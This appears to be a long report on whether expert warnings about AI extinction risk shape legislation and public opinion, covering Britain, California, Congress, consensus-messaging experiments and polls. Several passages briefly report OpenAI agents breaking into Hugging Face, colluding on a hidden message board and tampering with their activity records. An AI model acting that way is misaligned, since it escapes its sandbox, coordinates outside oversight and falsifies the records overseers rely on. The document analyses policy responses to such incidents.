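In September 2026, 22 researchers took another approach by writing a full paper with an argument, evidence and recommendations, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less.

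The argument depends on whether AI systems doing AI research would improve their successors faster than the problems get harder. Economists measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but fades if it is below 1, because each advance makes the next one too hard. One analysis of past data found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all the research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But something else might well get in the way. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, and say explosive progress may be impossible if experiments need ever more of it.

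They set out three urgent priorities for governments: to find out how far companies have automated AI research, to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and to prepare for its effects. But they say only that policymakers "should consider" most of the concrete measures, such as standard reports on automation, independent evaluation of systems before companies use them internally, and limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. They also leave policymakers to choose the thresholds that decide which companies the strictest rules cover.

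This is much more useful to someone drafting a bill than a single sentence about extinction. Because the paper gives a list of options, it can include people who would never sign the same demand. It also relies less on extinction than readers might expect from its best-known authors. Its discussion of risks includes extinction only as the most extreme outcome that could follow if humans lost control, and treats the erosion of checks on power as a separate danger.

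The five texts should not be counted as five separate findings of expert concern, because many of the same people signed several of them. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction sentence and the superintelligence statement and helped write the paper. Pachocki and Clark signed "Pacing the Frontier" and then joined Hinton and Bengio. A legislator who receives all five texts still learns something important, which is that one group of eminent people is persistently worried.

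### What signers of the pause letter believed

In spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. Their 143 emails led to 37 contributions and 21 interviews, which they describe in *Why They're Worried* (2023). Almost none of the signers had much hope that the companies would pause for six months. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned about.

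Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University also signed, though he thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. An anonymous signer had not read the whole letter. They signed because they wanted someone to listen. Several signers hoped to alert regulators or the public, and a few thought the letter would give companies an excuse to be careful without appearing to fall behind.

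Every respondent agreed that AI was developing too fast or with too little restraint, but for different reasons, including misinformation, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots, environmental damage and the power of a few companies. A government that read the letter as a warning about extinction would have misunderstood why many people signed it.

The study is small, and its authors call it a class paper without peer review. They also contacted nearly every early signer from MIT, who may differ from the rest. But interviewees checked how the paper represented them, and a few dozen people are enough to refute the assumption that a signature means agreement with the text. Nobody has shown that the same applies to the extinction sentence. That sentence contains only one claim, so it would be harder to sign for unrelated reasons.

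### Britain in 2023

If a policy merely follows an expert warning, that is weak evidence that the warning caused it. The evidence is stronger if an official cites the experts as a reason, although politicians like to quote experts who support what they already meant to do. It is stronger still if a bill changes to match the experts' advice. It helps to ask what would probably have happened if the experts had kept quiet.

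British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded within a day or so of the Center for AI Safety publishing its one-sentence statement, saying that the government was looking at the matter very carefully. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the statement was published, Britain announced the world's first summit on AI safety, which it held at Bletchley Park that November. In a speech shortly before the summit, Sunak quoted the statement in full to explain why governments should take the loss of control over AI seriously.

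Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The one-sentence statement appeared six days later, so it can't have introduced him to the idea. ChatGPT had also made ambitious governments want to lead on AI. Britain would probably still have held some kind of summit without the statement, but it might have said less about losing control of AI. Sunak used the signers' authority to defend that concern, which many people found far-fetched.

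The outcome also shows the limits of a sentence that asks for nothing specific, because a government could decline to regulate AI without contradicting it. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm, and Britain set up an institute to test frontier models. But Sunak said in the same speech that his government would not rush to regulate, and it passed no law on frontier AI.

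### California from 2024 to 2026

Experts were more deeply involved in California, on both sides. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic dangers, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. A political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. Fei-Fei Li, an equally prominent computer scientist at Stanford, argued that it would damage research and small companies. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

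Newsom then asked Li and two other scholars to lead a group advising the state. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and that the law protect employees who speak out. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, already dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements that developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and said he was following the report. Newsom signed the bill that September.

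Of the three cases, this one has the clearest documented influence. The bill's text changed after experts gave advice, and its author cited that advice as the reason. Without the report, California would probably have had a narrower law or another veto. But Wiener had wanted stricter duties a year before, so the experts did not have to persuade him. They helped by finding rules that the governor would accept, which were weaker than those in SB 1047. SB 53 does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, two provisions that Hinton and Bengio's support had not been enough to save.

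SB 53 also draws on experts without settling whether AI might kill everyone. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Chan and colleagues list it among reporting laws that either do not adequately cover how companies use AI in their own research or do not specify what companies should report.

By 2026 lawmakers could also cite events. On 3 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that recent hacks by AI agents should serve as "a warning shot". The following week, Newsom signed two more bills, on independent verification of AI systems and on a register of AI auditors, the Los Angeles Times reported. Anthropic's researchers gave their warnings that same week,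 but the legislature's session had ended on 31 August, so the warnings could at most have affected Newsom's decision to sign.

### Washington in September 2026

The researchers who spoke out that week gave different warnings. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI as well as Anthropic, accused both of recklessly racing to build systems they can't fully control or understand. Evan Hubinger gave a probability of human extinction. Paul Christiano, who had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", Chivers reported. The researchers agreed that the danger was close, but their statements contained no shared proposal that Congress could adopt.

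Senator Bernie Sanders planned a private briefing on the dangers of AI for 16 September. On 10 September, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named the invited experts: Hinton, Future of Life Institute president Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. The briefing was not a formal hearing, as *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026) makes clear, so there was no sworn testimony or public record.

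Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to create safeguards, and he called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl". NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026) also quotes him as saying "We need to slow down." Sanders had invited both parties. But John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican there, according to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), which draws on NBC News.

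Kennedy said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior and independent species would be enough for Congress to take the danger seriously, though he doubted that Congress was ready to seek a global solution. Disagreement about the probability may therefore matter less than it seems, because Hubinger's estimate and the median AI researcher's are both well above 1%. Still, Kennedy probably hadn't got this view from Hinton. He was also promoting his own bill to stop AI agents escaping human control, which another Republican, Rand Paul, had blocked.

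The break-in seems to have moved Congress more than the warnings did. SBS reports that it led senior members of both parties to reopen talks on AI rules. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the break-in with a bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their systems. In Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time*, Lieu says the incident showed how quickly an imagined danger could become real. The bill would very likely exist even if Coxon had not resigned.

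Experts can influence officials by finding out what happened and explaining it, even when nobody defers to their opinions about the future. Cotra and other outside researchers helped establish that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had communicated on a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. A legislator who heard only that an AI company had suffered a security breach might have treated the break-in as ordinary cybercrime.

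Politicians sometimes cite expert statements and AI incidents together. *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), released by Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office on 4 August, a week after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, cited both the letter and the hacking incidents. Gottheimer concluded that the country needed "clear, mandatory rules of the road for AI", though the letter did not include that demand. He used the letter's authority to argue for a policy that some of its signers might support and others, such as Schulman, might find premature.

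On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. It came 13 days after Hinton's briefing, but the timing does not show that the briefing led to it. The accord had no legal force and did not bring the slowdown Hinton had asked for. Public alarm, the wish to avoid binding rules and the companies' embarrassment over the summer's incidents could each have produced it without him. The warnings may have added to the pressure, but no official account shows that they did.

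The next day Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, testified before a Republican-chaired Senate subcommittee. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) puts the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. No joint statement in the series contains such an exact forecast. Senators could ask Kokotajlo how he had reached his figure, but they could not tell from his answer whether other experts would give the same one.

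### Whether officials share the concern

Officials may act on expert warnings because they share the experts' concerns, or because they find the warnings politically useful. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, surveyed 111 people who work or have worked in US national security about their views on AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised two of the joint statements, paid for the survey. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and people now serving in government. They answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026, before they could have known of the Hugging Face break-in.

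The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050. A catastrophe meant at least ten million deaths, roughly one person in 800, so the result is little evidence of their views on extinction. Even for this much smaller disaster, the median respondent gave a probability below 5%. Yet 61% said that the probability of an AI catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them put the chance below 5% but still at or above the level they would accept.

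Officials can therefore agree with experts that the risk deserves action without agreeing on how likely it is. Their main worry also differed from the experts'. 72% listed the deliberate misuse of AI by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, among their three greatest concerns. A third expected humans to lose control of AI permanently within ten years. At the launch, one of the survey's authors said that respondents were "very confident" of this, although only that third expected it.

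Support for binding rules was strong where the survey asked about a specific field. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, 93% favoured mandatory regulation of cyber risks from AI. They were specialists chosen for their experience, and few of them vote on legislation, but their answers are good evidence that alarm about AI extends beyond computer scientists and activists.

Local US politicians became more favourable to regulation earlier, and for other reasons. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The share who thought that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share with a negative view of AI's overall effect up to 2100 rose from 35% to 55%.

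The second survey wave followed the release of ChatGPT and the pause letter and overlapped with the extinction statement, so Hatz and colleagues can't separate the effects of the three. The officials' most common worries were surveillance (83% expected it to increase) and misinformation (69%). These are much closer to the worries researchers volunteer than to the subject of the joint statements. More than half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, which gives whoever informs them a good deal of influence.

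### Who chooses the experts

Critics have long objected that companies and wealthy donors decide which experts governments hear. When the one-sentence statement on extinction risk came out, the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since saying a product could end the world also makes it sound very powerful. Some critics also say that leading companies talk about danger to attract rules that new competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2023, Politico reported that the charity Open Philanthropy, which has spent heavily on reducing AI risk, was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies.

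One organisation, the Future of Life Institute, wrote the pause letter and the superintelligence statement, paid for the survey of national security officials, and announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026. Its president was also one of the experts at Sanders's briefing. An official could encounter the institute's work in several forms and think that independent sources had confirmed it. Respondents to the survey complained that policymakers depend on "industry voices" and have no capacity of their own to check what they hear.

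Companies are also selective about which causes they support. Willison (2026) compares "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic endorsed, with another open letter from that summer that it did not sign, about openly released models. Anthropic instead called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", in which rivals train their models on another company's output. Anthropic may be right about the dangers of this practice, but it would also benefit commercially from a crackdown.

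Defenders of the experts can answer that many have no such interest. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Coxon gave up his job. Employees who ask governments for the means to slow frontier AI could be lowering the value of their own shares, which makes it less likely that their warnings are marketing. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false, and the Hugging Face break-in happened regardless of who paid the people who investigated it.

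This is a better answer to the charge of bad faith than to the charge of selection, because honest experts can still give a one-sided picture if nobody invites those who disagree. Commercial motives are also harder to rule out when a proposal is specific, since a leading company might gain from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position. Chan and colleagues, several of whom work at such companies, warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every developer except one it favours.

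Surveys are a partial check on selection, because their respondents weren't chosen for their views. They suggest that the experts Congress heard in September are fairly typical in thinking the danger serious, but less typical on policy and timing. Hinton wants slower development, but only a minority of the researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey did. He told Congress that it had about a year to act, while the researchers as a group thought human-level machines were well over a decade away. Researchers' views may have moved closer to his since then, but a senator who heard only the briefing would not have known how much they had differed.

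## Whether hearing what experts think changes public opinion

The experts who warned Congress in September 2026 also reached the public through the news. Most of the evidence on whether hearing from experts changes people's minds comes from research on climate change. Psychologists there have spent over a decade testing consensus messages, which tell people how many experts agree on a claim. The usual message is that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing global warming.

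### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) argued in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* that telling people about scientific agreement changes their views in stages. The message first raises perceived consensus, the share of experts a person thinks agree. That increase makes people more confident that climate change is happening and that humans cause it, and more worried about it. Belief and worry then increase their support for action.

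The model starts with perceived consensus because people should find it easier to revise their idea of what scientists think than their own views. A conservative who doubts climate change can accept that most scientists believe in it without giving up anything that matters to her politically. The message also proposes no policy, so the model predicts a large effect on perceived consensus, smaller effects on belief and worry, and the smallest effect on support for action.

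Researchers who study mediation split the effect of a message into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + *a* × *b*

Here *a* is how many points the message adds to perceived consensus, and *b* is how much each of those points changes policy support. The indirect effect is *a* times *b*. The direct effect is any change in policy support that the message causes in other ways.

Suppose a message raises perceived agreement among experts by 10 points, and each point adds 0.1 to support for a policy on a 100-point scale. The indirect gain is 10 × 0.1, or 1 point. But suppose the message also irritates people who dislike being told what to think, which lowers average support by 1 point. This direct effect cancels the indirect gain, so average support doesn't change. A psychologist could truthfully report that the message had a positive indirect effect through perceived consensus, even though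 a campaigner would gain no support by broadcasting it.

### What the climate experiments found

The results of the 2015 experiment, which had 1,104 participants, fitted the model. Dan Kahan, who studies how people's values affect their views of science, reanalysed the data and disputed both the statistics and the conclusions. Landrum and Slater's *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research* recounts two of his objections to the questions. One question asked how much of climate change humans cause, "assuming" that it is happening, though at least a fifth of Americans reject that assumption. Another measured support for action by asking whether people should be doing more or less about climate change. Someone could answer "more" without being willing to accept the cost of a specific tax or regulation, which the question did not test.

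Kahan also questioned whether the message made any practical difference to support for action. The researchers who proposed the model replied that an indirect effect can be real even when the total effect is close to zero, and many statisticians agree. This can happen, for instance, if a message persuades Democrats and alienates Republicans in equal measure. The reply is a fair defence of the theory, but the total effect is what matters to anyone who wants the message to change policy.

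*The Gateway Belief Model* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2019) measured that total in a much larger experiment, with 6,301 Americans. Participants answered the same questions at the start and end of a survey. In between, half read the 97% message and the other half sorted words. To hide its purpose, the survey also included questions about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and a new Star Wars film.

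| Outcome (scale) | Change with message | Change without | Difference | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (0–100) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 16.19 | 0.88 |
| Belief that global warming is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Belief that humans cause it (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

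The last column shows each difference divided by the typical spread of the answers, so the rows can be compared. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.8 as a large one.

The message raised support for action by only 0.08 points on a seven-point scale, the same average gain as if eight people in every hundred had moved up one point and the rest had not changed. Even the large effect on perceived consensus may partly reflect memory, since a participant who reads "97%" and is soon asked what percentage of scientists agree can repeat the number.

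In standardised units, the message raised perceived consensus by 0.40, and each unit of perceived consensus was associated with 0.10 more support for action, so the message's indirect effect on support was 0.04. More than half of that association (0.06) did not pass through belief or worry, so the model describes the message's effect on perceived consensus better than the steps from there to support.

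The table compares everyone in this experiment who read the message with everyone who did not, and the differences were significant for all five outcomes. Landrum and Slater suggest that even this experiment found no significant effect on attitudes in the usual sense, because the direct paths from the message to the other outcomes were not significant. That seems mistaken, because by their own definition a direct effect is what remains after holding perceived consensus constant, and the gateway model predicts that little will remain.

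Other experiments have also found that the effect weakens from one step to the next. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. A single message had an average standardised effect of 0.55 on perceived consensus, but only 0.12 on belief in the facts. In 2024 another team tested climate messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The messages clearly raised perceived consensus and slightly raised belief and worry, but did not directly raise support for public action. Adding that most climate scientists also consider the situation a crisis made no difference.

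In the 2019 experiment, conservatives raised their estimates of the consensus more than liberals did, partly because they started lower (62% against 76%). This runs against a common fear that consensus messages backfire among people who distrust scientists. But Landrum and Slater cite several studies in which some groups reacted badly. Strong supporters of free markets in the United States, for example, trusted scientists less after reading a consensus message. Whether a message backfires probably depends on the audience and the topic, and AI is not yet as partisan as climate change.

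### Why the later steps are harder to prove

Participants in these experiments are randomly assigned to read the message or not, so the two groups are alike on average beforehand, and any later difference between them is an effect of the message. This applies to each row of the table separately. It does not show that the change in one row caused the change in the next, because increases in perceived consensus were not randomly assigned.

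Two hypothetical participants, Daniel and Ruth, both read the 97% message. Daniel trusts scientists, so he raises his estimate of the consensus by 30 points. The message also reminds him of a drought that ruined his brother's farm, and that memory increases his support for climate policy. Ruth thinks scientists exaggerate, and she changes neither her estimate nor her support. If most participants resemble Daniel or Ruth, those who raise their estimates the most will also raise their support the most. A mediation analysis will then find a strong link between the two, even if perceived consensus had no effect on support.

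The 2019 experiment partly guards against this by measuring how much each person changed. If Daniel had always been keener on climate policy than Ruth, that would not affect the result. But the two also react differently to the same sentence, and asking questions beforehand cannot fully correct for that difference.

A consensus message can also change what people think of the scientists. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) reports a nationally representative American experiment with 2,545 participants. Those who learned of the consensus on climate change came to see climate scientists as more credible, and especially as more skilled. This change accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change. An analysis that measures only perceived consensus can't separate its effect from that of credibility. Two further messages in the experiment,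 meant to improve people's view of climate scientists, both raised belief beyond what the consensus figure achieved alone.

On AI, whether the public trusts the experts could matter more than what percentage of them agree. Many of the best-known people who warn about extinction work, or used to work, for the companies that build the technology. A voter who suspects them of marketing might not trust them any more after learning that they agree with each other. A well-paid researcher's resignation might do more for his credibility than a long list of signatures, though it doesn't show how many others agree with him.

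### When experts are divided

About half of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. Nobody can truthfully say that 97% of AI researchers expect extinction, or that 97% agree on how likely it is, so it is important to know how the public responds to messages that report much less agreement.

Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, tested this on 696 psychology students in New Zealand. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and others that only 63% do, a figure Kerr and Wilson chose for the experiment. The 97% message raised students' average estimate of the consensus from 79% to 92%, while the 63% message lowered it from 79% to 67%. Other students read the same percentages about food scientists who consider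 genetically modified food safe. The 63% message barely changed their average estimate, because it was already 64%.

A report of divided opinion therefore moves people's estimates towards the number it contains, raising or lowering them depending on where they started. Landrum and Slater describe an experiment by Chinn and colleagues on topics that were not politically or religiously charged. Messages reporting 25% or 45% agreement made people think the science was less certain than a control group did, while messages reporting 65%, 85% or 95% agreement made no significant difference.

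An American experiment published in 2026 used a real and fairly modest majority, the 65% of scientists who favour more nuclear power. More than 1,600 participants estimated support for more nuclear power among either scientists or one of the two main political parties, saw the actual figure for five seconds, and estimated again. Those who saw the scientists' figure raised their estimates by about nine points more than the others. But larger rises were associated with less favourable views of nuclear power, the opposite of what the gateway model predicts.

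The researchers suggest that people felt bad on discovering how wrong they had been. A more ordinary explanation is at least as likely. People who started with very low estimates had the most room to raise them, and many of these people probably disliked nuclear power already. The researchers asked for opinions of nuclear power only after showing the figure, so they couldn't tell whether those opinions had changed. This is a version of the problem with Daniel and Ruth, and it may have given the link the wrong sign.

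How much expert agreement a campaign can report also depends on the claim. A campaign for more safety research could truthfully report that a large majority of AI researchers want it, and one against a slowdown that most of them did not ask for one. Either message might persuade people who had expected a different number.

Joint statements usually give no percentage. People who read them learn that hundreds of experts signed, but not how many saw the text and refused. Experiments suggest that vague messages do little to change how much agreement people perceive. In one study, people who read that "an overwhelming majority" of climate scientists agreed did not give significantly different estimates of the consensus from people who had read nothing, though messages with a number did raise estimates. Landrum and colleagues asked people what share of scientists has to agree before there is a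 consensus, and the average answer was 62%, so someone who hears that experts have reached a consensus on AI may picture a modest majority.

Opponents can also rebut a message about expert opinion on AI more easily than one about the climate. The message that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming is less persuasive when someone contests it, and *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes perceptions of scientific consensus as vulnerable to disinformation. A critic of AI warnings can contest them without any disinformation, by naming distinguished researchers who think the danger is negligible. Viewers of a televised debate with one expert on each side may also conclude that the field is evenly split.

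Still, disagreement among experts may weaken a warning less than it weakens a claim about the past. A traveller who learns that 30% of engineers think her plane will crash won't board it, even though the other 70% disagree. In the climate experiments, more agreement gave people more reason to believe a scientific claim. With a warning about extinction, people might support precautions even if only a minority of experts are worried. None of the experiments above tested a message of that kind, so their results for low percentages may not apply to it.

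### Consensus messages and arguments about AI

Research on the benefits of AI has already applied the gateway model. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which consensus messages raised perceived consensus, which made people think better of socially good AI and feel more hopeful about it. This in turn increased their support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness. The messages worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists work well together, and more through hope among those who were confident that they do.

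These increases are indirect effects, so they have the same weakness as the other mediation results. If they hold up, they suggest that consensus messages can shift opinion on a technology about which many people are undecided. They also suggest that a company seeking public money for AI research could use such messages as effectively as a campaigner seeking a moratorium.

The survey at the Harvard event in March 2026 bears on whether warnings about extinction change minds. About 180 people came to hear Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, answered a moderator's questions and counterarguments for 35, and then took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the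 event.

Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The survey offered seven ranges instead of asking for an exact number, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

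Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard a little about it before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This pattern would fit the arguments being new to some people and familiar to others, but the groups are tiny, and the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event.

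The event had no control group, such as a randomly chosen half of the invitees who didn't attend but were surveyed afterwards anyway. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the arguments, how much from answering the same question twice within about an hour, and how much from wanting to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the last problem but doesn't remove it. Soares and the moderator also wrote the study.

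The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and about half of the people in the room did not complete both surveys. They may have been unusually open to persuasion, or harder to persuade than the public because most had already heard a good deal about the subject. Almost no voter will ever listen to an expert's arguments for an hour, as this audience did. The result also doesn't test the gateway model, which concerns the effect of telling people how many experts agree.

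### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British. Participants read five news headlines with short summaries on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

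The extinction headlines increased people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Participants in all groups still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased people's belief that AI could cause them.

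In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and far from significant. The earlier drop was therefore probably due to chance, though the experiments can't rule out a small distraction effect.

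They also measured distraction narrowly. Participants rated each risk on its own scale, so they could become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about anything else. Newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time, so attention to superintelligence can leave less for problems such as biased hiring software. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes stated the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

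*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the simple idea that individuals get distracted, but notes that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. An experiment with headlines can't test that claim, because doing so would require comparing budgets, hearings and enforcement before and after extinction became a prominent topic.

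Even then it would be hard to identify the cause. One version of the critics' argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that this distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. The paper also questions whether more hype has to mean less attention to present harms, since companies appear very concerned about harms that could damage their brands. It accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but expresses doubt that talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

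### Whether extinction warnings move people to act

Another criticism is that warnings about extinction do too little. In a democracy, an issue needs salience, meaning that it matters to voters compared with other issues. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that talk of extinction does not produce salience, for three psychological reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress seem unreal to them. They also engage less with dangers that they can't connect to their own lives.

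The team surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would work better. It wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked from each set the messages most and least likely to make them act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups.

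This is good evidence that the respondents found those three extinction messages less compelling than the alternatives. It does not show that extinction messages fail to mobilise people, because the method only ranks messages against each other. If a charity tested three appeals that persuaded 12%, 10% and 8% of readers to donate, the third would rank last and still raise a lot of money. If the appeals persuaded 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%, the ranking would be the same, but all three would be failures. Distinguishing the two cases requires a comparison with people who read no message, and this survey had no such group.

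The team also didn't measure what anyone did. Respondents judged what would make them act, which people often misjudge. The team's focus groups give a reason for caution about jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A theme's score also depended on how its messages were worded. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, lowered the average for the whole mental health theme.

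The psychological explanation is also incomplete. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has shown these mechanisms at work with AI. Some of their evidence counts against the idea that people turn away from AI warnings because they mention death. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after news reports about teenagers who had killed themselves following long conversations with chatbots, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction in the message test. The lack of a personal connection explains these results better, because a parent can imagine losing a child far more easily than the end of humanity.

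The search data are weaker evidence that warnings have failed. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement appeared, so the statement attracted some interest, though it was small and soon faded. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the suicides made news in August 2025. But people who want a law don't necessarily search for "AI regulation", and the team calls such data an imperfect guide to lasting engagement.

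Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms that people already recognise, and to ask for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for damage. They admit that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots. Their survey took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Campaigners who warn about losing control of AI can now describe a real event instead of asking people to imagine one, and the same three messages might rank differently if they mentioned the break-in.

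## What the public believes and what has moved it

Most Americans see some risk that AI could destroy humanity, and larger majorities want the government to restrain the companies that build it. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, days after the warnings from Anthropic's researchers. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico combined the three groups and reported that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted by Common Dreams. Excluding those who saw a moderate risk, the figure is 37%.

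Other polls that autumn produced figures well above and well below Politico's. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI's Potential Threat to Humanity*. But when ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults on 9–13 October to rate various risks, only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%).

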